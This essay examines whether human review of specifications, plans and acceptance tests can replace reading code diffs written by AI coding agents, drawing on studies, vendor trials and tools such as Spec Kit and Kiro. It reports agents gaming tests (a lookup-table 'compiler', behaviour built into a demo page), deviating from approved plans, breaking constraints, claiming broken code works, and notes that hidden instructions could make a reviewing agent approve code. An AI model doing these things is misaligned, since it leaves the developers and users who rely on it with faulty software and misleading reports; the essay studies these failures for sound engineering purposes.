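# Reviewing specifications, plans and tests instead of code diffs when AI agents write the software

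## What people review when an agent writes the code

In most software teams, one person writes a change and another reads it before it joins the shared codebase, a practice called code review. The writer submits the change as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it. The reviewer then reads the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes.

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools to search files, edit code and run commands. A developer describes a task in ordinary English, and the agent often returns a finished diff faster than anyone can read it, which makes it hard for people to review every diff. One proposed solution is upstream review, in which people check the specification, the agent's plan or the acceptance tests before the agent writes the code, and then accept any code that passes the approved tests.

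Some developers already work roughly this way. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Addy Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who now builds alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans, agents work from them for hours, and an automated gate checks the result before it merges. Osmani thinks this is rational for Chen but would go badly for a team with many users and an old codebase.

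### From request to merge

A change starts with a request, often only a sentence or two. In spec-driven development, the next step is to write a specification, or spec, that states what the software must do and when the result counts as correct. Often the agent drafts the spec and a person corrects it.

People next review the plan, in which the agent describes how it will make the change, including the files, steps and design choices involved. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* describes the process for one widely available agent. The developer asks for a plan, revises it with the agent until it matches what they want, and then tells the agent to carry it out. When the agent finishes, the developer reads the diff and creates a pull request once they are satisfied. This process doesn't require a separate spec or acceptance tests.

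Acceptance tests are automated checks, derived from the spec, that decide whether the team accepts the result. Either a person or the agent can write them, and the choice matters. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents had to write full test suites for 165 open-source applications from the specs alone. On average, 88% of the tests were valid, meaning that a correct program passes them, but the suites did worse at catching bugs that the researchers had planted. The agents understood the specs well enough to build programs that passed up to 93% of the reference tests, so they were better at building the software than at checking it.

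An agent can also write the same mistake into both the code and the test. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. Some of the failures were mundane, such as a function whose name differed from the one the hidden tests used. But some of the agents' tests checked the right behaviour against a wrong expected answer.

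Once the code exists, the agent runs the tests and edits the code until they pass. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository's administrators can choose to block a merge until automated checks pass, until a set number of reviewers approve, or both. If approvals are required, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that someone other than the person who gave the agent its task must approve. That reviewer had to be a person until September 2026, when GitHub began letting administrators count its AI reviewer's approval towards the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this feature as a public preview that is off by default. Where administrators turn it on, an approved pull request no longer implies that a person read the diff.

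### How far reading has fallen behind

The best single measurement comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

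This firm was enthusiastic about AI and put no cap on what developers could spend on it, so He and colleagues treat the productivity gain as an upper bound, not an industry average. They also found no rise in the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones. That is weak support for reading less code, because developers don't undo a change if they haven't noticed its bug.

The decline looks more uneven in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers repositories from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI throughout. The typical rate for AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when each contributor was given equal weight, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it. The rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators" fell below 30% in the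 full sample and to about 40% in repositories active throughout.

### Three degrees of reliance on a spec

If people are going to read specs instead of code, it matters what happens to the spec afterwards. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three of the tools and distinguishes three degrees of spec-driven development in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025). She defines a spec as a structured document in natural language that describes behaviour and guides a coding agent, though she had also heard people use the word for any detailed prompt.

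In spec-first work, someone writes the spec before the code and uses it for the task at hand, after which the team may drop it. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) notes that as the code changes, the spec goes out of date and the code becomes the primary record. Anyone who later wants to know what the program does has to read the code.

In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the spec and maintains it beside the code. Both describe the same behaviour, so someone or something has to make sure they agree. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) proposes an automated gate that treats the code as the primary artefact and checks it against the spec as a contract.

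Spec-as-source goes furthest, in that people edit only the spec and the agent generates the code from it. Tessl, one of the tools Böckeler tried, can put a do-not-edit comment at the top of a generated file. But when she generated code several times from one spec, the results differed. Approving a spec therefore doesn't determine which program you get, and each new version still needs checking.

Pure upstream review assumes that nobody needs to read the code, which fits spec-as-source. Most available tools don't go that far. *Introducing Consort* (2026) compares five frameworks, including its own, and classifies three as spec-first, two as spec-anchored and none as spec-as-source. A team can therefore easily end up treating the specs it approves as the lasting record, when that record is actually the code, which fewer people have read.

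### Four ways a change can go wrong

In an invented example, the manager of an online shop asks for a way to give customers partial refunds. An agent drafts a spec that lets staff refund any sum up to what the customer paid, minus earlier refunds, and returns the money to the customer's card. The plan is to use the shop's existing payments module, which also enters every refund in the accounts. The code will check the balance, send the money, then record the refund. One acceptance test refunds $30 on a $100 order and checks that the order page shows $70 left. A second test then requests an $80 refund and checks that it is refused. The manager approves the spec, plan and tests, the code passes, and the change is merged.

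Suppose the manager wanted staff to tick the damaged items and have the system work out the sum, but the spec lets them type in any number. This is misread intent, where the spec, plan or code expresses something other than what the requester wanted. The fault is common. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 26.95% of them the agent had misread the request, for instance by building an endless scroll for a developer who had asked for pagination and meant separate pages. In 44.10% of those misreadings, the developer's instructions had left out something important. The count includes only misreadings that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat.

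Now suppose a customer both emails and phones about a broken lamp, and two members of staff enter a $60 refund at the same moment. The code handles both requests at once. For each, it looks up the balance, finds $100 and sends the money, so the customer gets $120 back on a $100 order. The code would have refused the second request if it had come a minute later. The spec contains a limit, but neither the spec nor any test mentions simultaneous requests. This is a specification gap, which means a behaviour that matters but that no spec or test mentions. Osmani argues that an AI reviewer looks at the code that exists and rarely flags a requirement nobody wrote down, and he expects that people will still have to supply those missing requirements. The double refund is one of the easier gaps to catch, because engineers know this type of bug and may look for it. If the shop also wanted refunds to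 cancel loyalty points but nobody mentioned it, a reviewer could not tell from the code that the requirement was missing.

Plan deviation means that the code departs from the plan people approved. For example, the agent might issue refunds by calling the card company's service directly instead of using the payments module. Customers get the right money and the tests pass, but the refunds are never recorded in the company's accounts. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21,120 runs of one bug-fixing agent, points out that nothing forces an agent to follow a plan in its instructions. How closely the agent followed the standard plan (find the bug, reproduce it, fix it, validate the fix) varied with the underlying model. With GPT-5 mini, it usually skipped reproducing the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations. These were generic plans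 about the order of work, and the models were mostly small or old, so the rates may not apply to a stronger agent following a design that a person has approved. Still, in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most frequent complaint was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint (38.33% of episodes).

Last, the agent could write code that changes the figure on the order page but never sends any money, and both tests would pass. This is test gaming, which means the code passes the tests without providing the behaviour they are meant to check. It can happen without any intent to cheat.

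An agent can pass nearly all the tests without delivering the product it was asked to build. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for a different web framework, with instructions that ruled out a mere demo. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run a suite of 222 tests as it worked. Eleven of those runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of the twelve, however, the agent had built at least one major part of the table's behaviour into the demo page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the unused library code, the scores didn't change. One run contained no library at all. The six runs without access to the tests produced real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the tests. Access to the tests thus got the agents to finish the table's behaviour,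 but in many runs they didn't deliver all of it as a reusable library. The study covered only one task and two agents, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common this is.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness across 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, their term for gaming the tests. That seems too strong, because a program written with no attempt to game the tests would show the same gap if its parts fit together badly. The distinction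 hardly matters to someone who accepts code because it passes the tests, since the code can be faulty either way.

The four refund faults differ in where a reader could catch them:

| Fault in the refund example | Spec | Plan | Acceptance tests | Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread intent: any sum, not chosen items | Yes, if the reader knows what the manager wanted | Unlikely; it follows the spec | Yes, with the same knowledge | Only with the same knowledge |
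| Specification gap: two refunds at once | Only by thinking of a case that isn't there | Perhaps; the check and the record are separate steps | Only by noticing that no test sends two requests together | Yes, for an engineer who looks for a missing lock |
| Plan deviation: payments module bypassed | No | No; the plan itself is sound | No | Yes, with the plan alongside |
| Test gaming: no money sent | No | No | Perhaps; no test checks that money moved | Yes |

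The spec is the best place to catch the misreading, because the manager can read a page of English and probably can't read the code. The other three faults are best caught in the diff, which reviewers would no longer read under upstream review. Better tests could catch all three, but someone would have to think of them first. Because this case is invented, it can't show how often each fault occurs, or whether a tired reviewer with forty diffs in the queue would have spotted any of them.

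Two questions remain to check against the real cases. Does upstream review scale, given that agents can write specs, plans and tests as quickly as code, and someone has to read those too? And what does it miss that a person reading the diff would have caught?

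## The proposal to replace code review with review of intent

In *How to Kill the Code Review* (2026), Ankit Jain argues for pure upstream review, in which people approve what the software should do and nobody reads the code. Jain is the founder and chief executive of Aviator, which sells tools for this way of working. The newsletter Latent Space published the essay with a note from its editor, who had just released an AI review tool and wasn't ready to go as far as Jain.

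### Jain's argument

The essay comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't read all the code that agents produce.
2. Getting another agent to read it doesn't solve the problem, because that agent has the same blind spots as the one that wrote it.
3. Human judgement is worth most before the code exists, when a team can still ask whether it is solving the right problem.
4. Several automated checks together can establish that the code does what people approved.
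5. So people should approve the intent and leave the code to the checks.

Jain concludes that people must not write or review code. The software company StrongDM follows both rules.

He supports the first premise with data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time rose by 91%. He adds that code review only became ubiquitous around 2012–2014, so teams shipped software without it for decades. But when a team skipped review in 2005, whoever wrote a change knew how it worked, whereas nobody knows how an agent's code works if nobody reads it.

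The third premise is hard to dispute, and *socialize the plan* (2026) gives a further reason to believe it. When a person has written the code by hand, an objection to the design wastes their work. With an agent, the team can change the plan and run it again, so criticism of the plan wastes little work. But this also weakens Jain's case, because if code is easy to regenerate, a design fault found in the diff is easy to fix too, and the main effort left is reading the diff.

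The proposal depends mostly on the fourth premise. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly supports Jain by comparing agents to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. For decades, hardly anyone has needed to inspect a compiler's output. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, mocked the essay online, and one person replied that they would agree as soon as generative AI translated specs reliably and deterministically. The analogy does fail on this point, because a compiler's input has a defined meaning, whereas Böckeler got different programs from one spec. The checks therefore have to provide the reliability that the agent lacks.

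### Five layers of checks

Jain concedes that language models often deviate from instructions and will claim that broken code works. He proposes five layers of checks, none of them perfect, in the hope that one catches what another misses. The invented refund feature helps show what each layer could catch.

He would start by having about three agents attempt the same change. A program can then rank the attempts by how many checks they pass, how small the diff is and whether they add dependencies (outside code the software relies on). This helps when one agent makes a mistake that the others avoid, but it doesn't address misread intent, because all three agents work from the same spec, which lets staff type in any sum. The ranking could even make the double refund more likely. An attempt that locks the order during payment needs a few more lines than one that doesn't, and both pass every test,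 so the version with the bug has the smaller diff.

Deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time, come next. They include tests, type checks and rules about the code, such as a ban on including passwords or a requirement that payments code store every amount in one standard format. A rule that refunds must go through the payments module would catch the plan deviation without anyone reading the diff. Someone has to think of that rule, but only once. In Aviator's *How long before we stop reading the code?* (2026), Jain suggests that a team sorting its last 100 review comments might find 45 that could become fixed rules, 30 that could become tests and 25 that need judgement. He gives no data for this split, but any team can check it against its own comments.

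People write the acceptance criteria. Jain wants them to use behaviour-driven development, in which a team describes the expected behaviour in ordinary language and turns the descriptions into automated tests. The criteria have to come from the spec, before the code exists, so that the agent doesn't decide what to test. Nobody then reads the implementation unless a test fails. In the refund example, this layer is the most likely to catch the misreading.

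Jain also wants agents to have narrow permissions. An agent fixing a date bug should have access only to the relevant file and its tests. Changes that touch login code, the database schema or dependencies should automatically go to a person. This breaks his own rule that people must not review code, and the time his system saves depends largely on how often it happens.

The last layer is adversarial verification, in which one agent writes the code, a second checks it and a third tries to break it. The coding agent doesn't know what the second will check, which makes it harder to game the tests. The third agent might well test the refund feature by sending two requests at once. But Jain argued earlier that a second agent has the same blind spots as the first, and he doesn't explain why these agents would be different. Using several layers catches more errors only if the layers miss different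 ones. Jain gives no evidence on how often they do, and none of the five would catch the missing rule about loyalty points.

### Aviator's trial

In March 2026, Aviator's *What if Code Review Happened Before the Code was Written?* described a test of part of this system on one of the company's own products. The team wanted a settings system in which each code repository could override the global defaults. Building it required changes to the database, the programming interface and the web page where users edit the settings.

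Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the team questions and drafted a spec, which the team then reviewed. Writing and reviewing it took two days of team time. The reviewers caught a missing requirement about what users should see, a feature that may have been too vague to build, and a reference to a database table that didn't exist. They also asked for input validation and caching, which reviewers more often raise when reviewing code. The final spec had 14 acceptance criteria, divided into 65 checkable items.

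The agent then wrote about 6,000 lines in five hours. Tests made up 40% of the lines, and automatically generated files made up 20%. In the third of four phases, the agent ran out of context, the amount of text that a model can work with at once. It rewrote its task list and started the phase again. A second agent checked the 65 items in six minutes and reported 60 passes, four failures and one partial pass. Aviator estimates that this check would have taken a person hours.

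The team reviewed the code anyway and made 38 comments, 13 of them about style. Reviewers also repeatedly objected to needless abstractions and redundant helper functions. They found few bugs, and the main one was an editor that held out-of-date information. Aviator claims that code which meets the acceptance criteria can be merged with confidence. If that were right, the reviewers should have found nothing important. Aviator doesn't say whether the second agent had already flagged the editor bug, or whether anyone checked the agent's 60 passes, so we know it took six minutes but not how accurate it was.

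Aviator acknowledges some limits. The feature was medium-sized with clear boundaries, and the company doesn't know whether the approach works for exploratory projects, where a spec can't capture the full intent. It is also still learning how to write a precise spec without spending more time on it than coding would have taken.

Jain's later accounts are less careful. In Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*, he retells the trial but leaves out the human code review and the bug it found. He also replies to critics that a spec can be as short as an ordinary ticket and needn't take days. By July he was recommending that reviewers read eight lines covering the acceptance criteria, what the change should not do and what it could affect. The trial used a 65-item spec that took two days, so it is no evidence that eight lines are enough. Jain had also softened his main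 claim by July, telling readers to keep code reviews but concentrate on intent, decisions and evidence.

### How much time it could save

Suppose it takes s hours to read a spec and d hours to read a diff. People still have to read a share p of the diffs, because a check failed or the change touched something sensitive. The human time per change is then

s + p·d

compared with d if people read every diff. Take some invented numbers: d = 1, s = 0.4 and p = 0.3. Each change takes 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 hours, so the same people can handle 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many changes. Even if they never read a diff, each change still takes 0.4 hours, so the gain can't exceed d/s = 2.5.

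That is small compared with the growth in agent output. At the firm that He and colleagues followed, pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled (3.1/1.5 = 2.1). With these values of s and d, reviewers who were already fully occupied could keep up only by reading at most about 8% of the diffs.

To get past 2.5 without reading specs faster, a team needs each approved spec to cover more code. If a spec that takes 0.4 hours to read covers four changes instead of one, the reading time falls to 0.1 hours per change:

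| Arrangement (invented figures) | Human hours per change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| People read every diff | 1.0 | 1 |
| One spec per change, people read 30% of diffs | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 1.43 |
| One spec per change, people read no diffs | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| One spec per four changes, people read 30% of diffs | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 2.5 |
| One spec per four changes, people read no diffs | 0.1 | 10 |

A tenfold gain in this example requires broad specs and no diff reading. If people still read 30% of the diffs, the gain can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however broad the specs are. A tenfold gain also leaves a person six minutes to review a change that used to take an hour. A spec that covers four times as much code in the same number of words has to describe each behaviour more briefly or leave some out, and the agent decides whatever is missing. If the team lengthens the spec to restore those details,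 s rises and the gain shrinks.

Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology at KTH in Stockholm, also wants spec review to replace code review as the main check on quality. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), he gave Claude Code a 926-word spec for a small coding agent, and the resulting agent built another working agent from the same spec. He advises keeping a spec under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading, and leaves open whether the method works for much longer ones. At that speed of 100 words a minute, the 34,900-word spec for StrongDM's Attractor project would take nearly six hours to read. Monperrus also warns that a long spec may contain contradictions that only show up in complex interactions, so a careful reader could still miss them.

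Reading a spec is also not obviously quicker than reading the diff. Thoughtworks' *The code review is dead... long live the code review* gives 30 minutes as an example of how long a careful review of 500 lines takes. At that rate, one person could have reviewed all 6,000 lines from Aviator's trial in six hours, while the spec took two days. The comparison is a little unfair to Aviator, because those two days included design work that someone would have had to do anyway. But a team that counts only the time spent reading a finished spec will overestimate the time it saves.

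### Letting agents do the reviewing

Three months after the bootstrapping paper, Monperrus proposed in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that an independent agent, rather than a person, read each change, and that people step in when the agent is unsure or the risk is high. He agrees with Jain that a person who has to approve agent-written code will end up rubber-stamping it. Under his proposal, a routine change might need no human reading, which would leave only p·d in the formula. With d = 1 and p = 0.1, the gain would be tenfold. However, Monperrus still expects developers to write precise requirements, so some of the work of writing the spec remains.

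The paper contains no new experiment. Its main evidence that agents are capable enough is their score on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which they fix real bugs and each fix must pass the project's tests. SWE-bench doesn't measure whether a reviewing agent would notice what the tests miss. Monperrus also cites earlier work at Microsoft reporting that human reviewers rarely catch deep logical bugs and that review is mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If that is right, agents don't have to be very good at finding bugs to match people.

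Monperrus calls agent reviews deterministic, while Jain says the same code can get different reviews on different runs. Jain is right about the usual tools, since the output of language models is normally partly random. Monperrus accepts that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, so he would use several agents built on different models, require them to agree, and train them to abstain when they are unsure. He also accepts that an attacker could hide instructions in the code that make the reviewing agent approve it, a problem with no complete defence so far.

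One of the exceptions he allows is that people would still review changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. This exception is bigger than it looks, because an agent can't easily recognise such a change. In the refund example, an agent that hadn't been told about the loyalty points would have no reason to ask a person to review the change.

### Whether a precise spec is easier than code

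Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes the assumption that a specification is simpler than the code it describes. A reader of Jain's essay made a similar objection, that mathematicians use symbols because writing the same thing in words is tedious, and that a full spec is harder to write than the program. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026) comes from a software engineer with several decades of experience who largely agreed with this argument until late 2025.

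Jain answers that the spec isn't meant to replace a programming language and doesn't have to be as precise as one. This meets the objection, but if the spec is less precise than the code, the agent makes the remaining decisions, and under his original rules nobody reads them. Sometimes that is harmless. The 926-word spec probably worked because a capable model can fill in the usual design of a coding agent, but it would have to guess at one shop's policy on loyalty points.

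Markus Eisele, who writes about software development, argues for a compromise in O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development*. With no spec, a person has to judge every result against the real goal, while a full formal spec takes a lot of work to write but makes more of the checking automatic. He argues that a spec between these extremes usually takes the least work overall, with enough structure, examples and automated checks that reviewers don't have to guess. His *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* (2026) describes the aim as enough specification to make correctness checkable.

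Specs also need upkeep, which the formula above leaves out. Eisele's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* describes how, after six months of spec-driven work, requirements, designs, plans and task lists can pile up beside the code and fall weeks behind it. His *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (October 2026) gives an example of where this can lead. Eisele changed a shopping cart rule from 30 days to 90. The old tests still passed and every requirement was still linked to its test, but the tests didn't check the new rule. A team that accepts any code that passes the approved tests would have had no warning.

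Eisele also tried formal methods, which check software by mathematical proof or exhaustive search. One tool searched a model of an inventory system and found a sequence of events in which two callers could both reserve the last item, a fault much like the double refund. However, checking the model didn't show that the Java code was correct.

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, uses formal proof to check the code itself. The team approves a plain statement of intent, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." The tool turns what it can into a formal spec, tries to prove that the code meets it for every possible input, and uses tests for the rest. A successful proof would rule out plan deviation and test gaming for the properties in the formal spec. But GitHub Next warns that a model left to write its own formal spec tends to prove statements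 that rule out almost nothing. People still have to judge whether the formal version captures what they meant, and a proof won't reveal a requirement that nobody stated.

### What teams learn by reading code

In *What are code reviews even for?*, Brian Houck (2026) of DX, a company that measures developer productivity, worries less about bugs than about the other benefits teams would lose without code review. He argues that it is also how engineers share knowledge, come to feel responsible for each other's code and teach junior colleagues how experienced ones think. At Meta, lines of code per change rose 106% in a year and changes per developer rose 51%, and Houck accepts that the current review load is unsustainable. But he wants to reduce it according to risk, so that people keep reading the changes that need judgement.

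His main example is RADAR, Meta's system for automatically reviewing changes of low to medium risk. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, of which over 331,000 went into the codebase. Developers reverted these about a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Some of the difference arises because the system selects safer changes in the first place, but the figures do show that a large company can automate the review of many diffs without obvious harm. The RADAR team warns that knowledge sharing could suffer as automation expands.

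Rachel Laycock, the chief technology officer of Thoughtworks, debated Houck on a panel and then published a reply, *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026). She asks why a team should wait until the code is finished to have these conversations. She argues that junior engineers learn more from working beside an experienced engineer than from comments on a finished change. Teams that care about architecture should, in her view, design together at a whiteboard and then automate checks on their decisions. People would still review code in exceptional cases, such as when a change crosses a security boundary, could affect a large part of the system or leaves the team unsure.

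Laycock is probably right that pairing teaches better than a queue of diffs, but her alternative also takes people's time. If two people each spend 0.4 hours on every spec, s becomes 0.8, and with 30% of diffs still read, each change takes 1.1 hours, which is more than the one hour it took to read the diff. A team might still choose it, since the same session produces the design and trains the junior engineer. Everyone in the room would understand the design they agreed on, but they wouldn't necessarily know whether the agent had followed it.

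### Where practitioners disagree

The most systematic account of these disagreements is *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and mapped 67 cause-and-effect relationships that practitioners believe in. The study shows what people argue about, but it isn't a poll and doesn't establish who is right. Its sources include vendors' marketing and possibly AI-written text.

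The map shows wide agreement that agents increase the review load and that overloaded reviewers read less closely. Only three of its relationships are contested. Two concern how automated review affects code quality and security. Some practitioners report that it catches real defects, while others say it misses important bugs and creates false confidence. The third is whether rules about review slow a team down. The answer seems to depend on whether people must approve every change or only the risky ones. Houck and Laycock both want something close to the second option.

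One claim on the map counts directly against Jain. Agarwal and colleagues propose that when reviewers concentrate on intent and architecture, the team understands its own code less and less, even if everyone reviews attentively, and that later reviews get harder because fewer people know how the system works. Nobody has tested this yet. If it is true, reviewers would need more time for the remaining diffs the longer a team relied on upstream review, and the formula's fixed d would be too optimistic.

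The researchers also studied public projects on GitHub, where human review of agents' pull requests became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by people. This is the opposite of the trend at the firm that He and colleagues followed. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

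## Spec Kit and Kiro: approving requirements, designs and task lists

Two popular tools already have people approve documents before an agent writes any code. Spec Kit, which GitHub released in September 2025, is a free toolkit that works with many companies' coding agents. Kiro is Amazon's code editor, which has its own agent. In both, the agent also writes the documents, and the developer corrects and approves them. Unlike Jain, neither company tells developers to stop reading code. In *Spec-driven development with AI*, GitHub instead promises them small, focused changes to review.

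### From a request to a task list

A developer runs Spec Kit by typing commands into the agent's chat, and a post by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) lists the files that each command produces. The first command creates a "constitution", a set of rules for every change to the project. For each feature, the developer describes what they want and why, and the agent expands that into a spec. Next the developer names the technologies and constraints, and the agent writes a plan, research notes, a data model and descriptions of the interfaces between components. Two more commands make the agent break the plan into tasks and carry them out.

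GitHub tells developers to check each document before moving on. In the basic process, they approve a document by typing the command for the next stage. GitHub's *Spec Kit* lists two optional commands for checking. One asks the developer about vague parts of the spec, and the other compares the spec, plan and tasks to find contradictions and omissions. Teams that want a formal approval step can install one, such as the "Plan Review Gate", from GitHub's list of community extensions.

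Kiro asks for approval more explicitly. According to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the agent first writes the requirements, including edge cases and error handling, and the developer adds any that are missing. Once the developer confirms the requirements, the agent writes a design covering the architecture, data models and testing strategy, and then a task list.

Kiro's *Using specifications for complex work* says users can approve each document by typing "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". This approval doesn't show whether the user has read the document. The guide also warns that the final code may differ from the samples in the design, and that developers will probably still need to review and test tasks that Kiro has marked complete.

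Kiro writes its acceptance criteria in a fixed pattern called EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax). Each criterion names an event and the response it should produce. In the invented refund example, one criterion might be:

> WHEN a staff member requests a refund larger than the remaining balance THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse the refund

This is easy to turn into a test because it has a clear trigger and a visible result. Kiro's *Feature Specs* adds that the format encourages people to think through all the conditions. The format does require the writer to name one condition per criterion, but someone still has to think of the case where two refund requests arrive at once.

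### Two trials from autumn 2025

Böckeler used both tools in September 2025 and published her findings that October. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it wrote four user stories (short statements of what a user wants and why) with a total of 16 acceptance criteria. In one story, a developer wanted a function to handle edge cases "gracefully", which is too vague to test.

She used Spec Kit for a larger feature, a pop-up window to summarise data from an existing dashboard. The tool produced a lot of Markdown, a plain-text format, and the files repeated each other and the existing code. "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files," she wrote. She never finished the feature. She thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review the results, and would have felt more in control.

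The agent also didn't reliably follow the documents. During planning, it correctly described some existing classes (units of code) in its research notes, but later it mistook those descriptions for new requirements and wrote the classes again. A person approving the notes would have seen nothing wrong with them, whereas the diff would have shown the duplicates. At other times the agent followed rules too eagerly, including one from the constitution.

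In November 2025, a developer at the consultancy Scott Logic ran a trial with more measurements, removing a feature of about 1,000 lines from a hobby app for go-kart racing and rebuilding it in two parts with Spec Kit and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, the developer also built it in their usual way, with short prompts and a review after each step.

| | Spec Kit: managing tracks | Spec Kit: adding GPS | Usual method |
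|---|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 33.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Markdown | 2,577 lines | 2,262 lines | None |
| Code | 689 lines | About 300 lines | About 1,000 lines |
| Human review | 3.5 hours | About 2 hours | 24 minutes, including testing and small fixes |

For the first part, the developer spent 30 minutes reviewing the code and three hours reviewing the documents. In the earlier formula, s was six times d, so approving documents instead of reading code would have taken the developer longer. The developer said that two of those three hours, spent on the plan and its supporting files, might have been unnecessary. Even without those two hours, reviewing the documents took twice as long as reviewing the code. One of the supporting files described a module in 444 lines, about four times the length of the finished module.

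The spec took only 15 minutes to review and adjust, half the time the code took. A developer who reviewed only the spec could have saved time but would have missed a bug. The app didn't work when the developer first launched it, because one form used a list of tracks that the code never loaded. The developer couldn't see how to correct this in the spec, and the agent agreed that the spec wasn't at fault. The agent fixed the bug after the developer pasted the error message into the chat.

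The trial put Spec Kit at a disadvantage in some ways. The developer had already built the feature and knew exactly what they wanted, so they could learn little from writing a spec. They also changed the constitution, which by default favoured writing tests first, to allow manual checks instead. The trial therefore measured the extra work the documents created without the acceptance tests that upstream review depends on.

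### What has changed since

Kiro has since tried to fix the problem Böckeler had with the small bug. Kiro's *New spec types* explains that the original process was too inflexible for developers who were fixing bugs or already had a design in mind. They can now start from the design or choose a bugfix spec. According to Kiro's *Specs*, a bugfix spec records the current behaviour, the expected behaviour and what must stay the same. That should suit a small bug better than four user stories.

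A second change reduces the number of approvals. In *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, Sharma concedes that approving every step can be more process than a problem needs, and describes a mode in which Kiro asks two to four questions, then writes the requirements, design and tasks without stopping. Kiro's August 2026 documentation calls this mode Quick Spec and recommends the standard process for high-stakes or unfamiliar work. Quick Spec saves reading time because developers no longer have to approve the requirements or design. A developer who skips those files has approved only the answers to a few questions and perhaps a task list.

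Kiro can also analyse the requirements before anyone approves them. It samples several interpretations of each requirement and asks the developer to choose when they differ. For example, "remove the record" could mean erasing it or hiding it. A separate logical check looks for contradictory rules and cases that no rule covers. These checks could catch some misread intent and some specification gaps. But a rule that lets staff refund any sum is clear and consistent, so it gives these checks nothing to flag, even though the manager wanted something else.

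Kiro's editor offers property-based testing of the code, in which a program generates many inputs and checks that a general rule always holds. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, discussed the technique on SE Radio (2026) as a way to reason about behaviour without reading code line by line. The shop could test that refunds never total more than the customer paid, which would expose the double refund if the test sent requests at the same time.

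Spec Kit has grown mostly through add-ons. By May 2026, GitHub listed 30 supported agents and 105 community extensions. A newer extension, which appears in GitHub's September 2026 instructions, helps teams research an idea and decide whether to proceed before writing a spec. It might prevent some wasted specs, but it also gives people more documents to read.

The models have improved too, so the 2025 running times and error rates are out of date. A newer model might well have loaded the list of tracks. But people don't read any faster, so review times will fall only if the documents get shorter or people skip some of them.

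### Whether approval binds the agent

When a person approves a plan, they expect the agent to follow it. Spec Kit relies mostly on written instructions to make that happen. A developer at Scott Logic looked at the custom agents Spec Kit installs and found that they were basically prompts. Böckeler notes that an AI interprets Spec Kit's checklists, so nothing guarantees that the agent will follow them.

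Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied how well instructions of this kind work. They used neither Spec Kit nor Kiro but a workflow of their own for Claude Code, with more checks:

1. The user approves a record of decisions, then a spec, a plan and a task list.
2. A reviewing agent compares each document with a fixed list of defects.
3. A coordinating agent gives each task to a new coding agent, which may change only the files named in that task.
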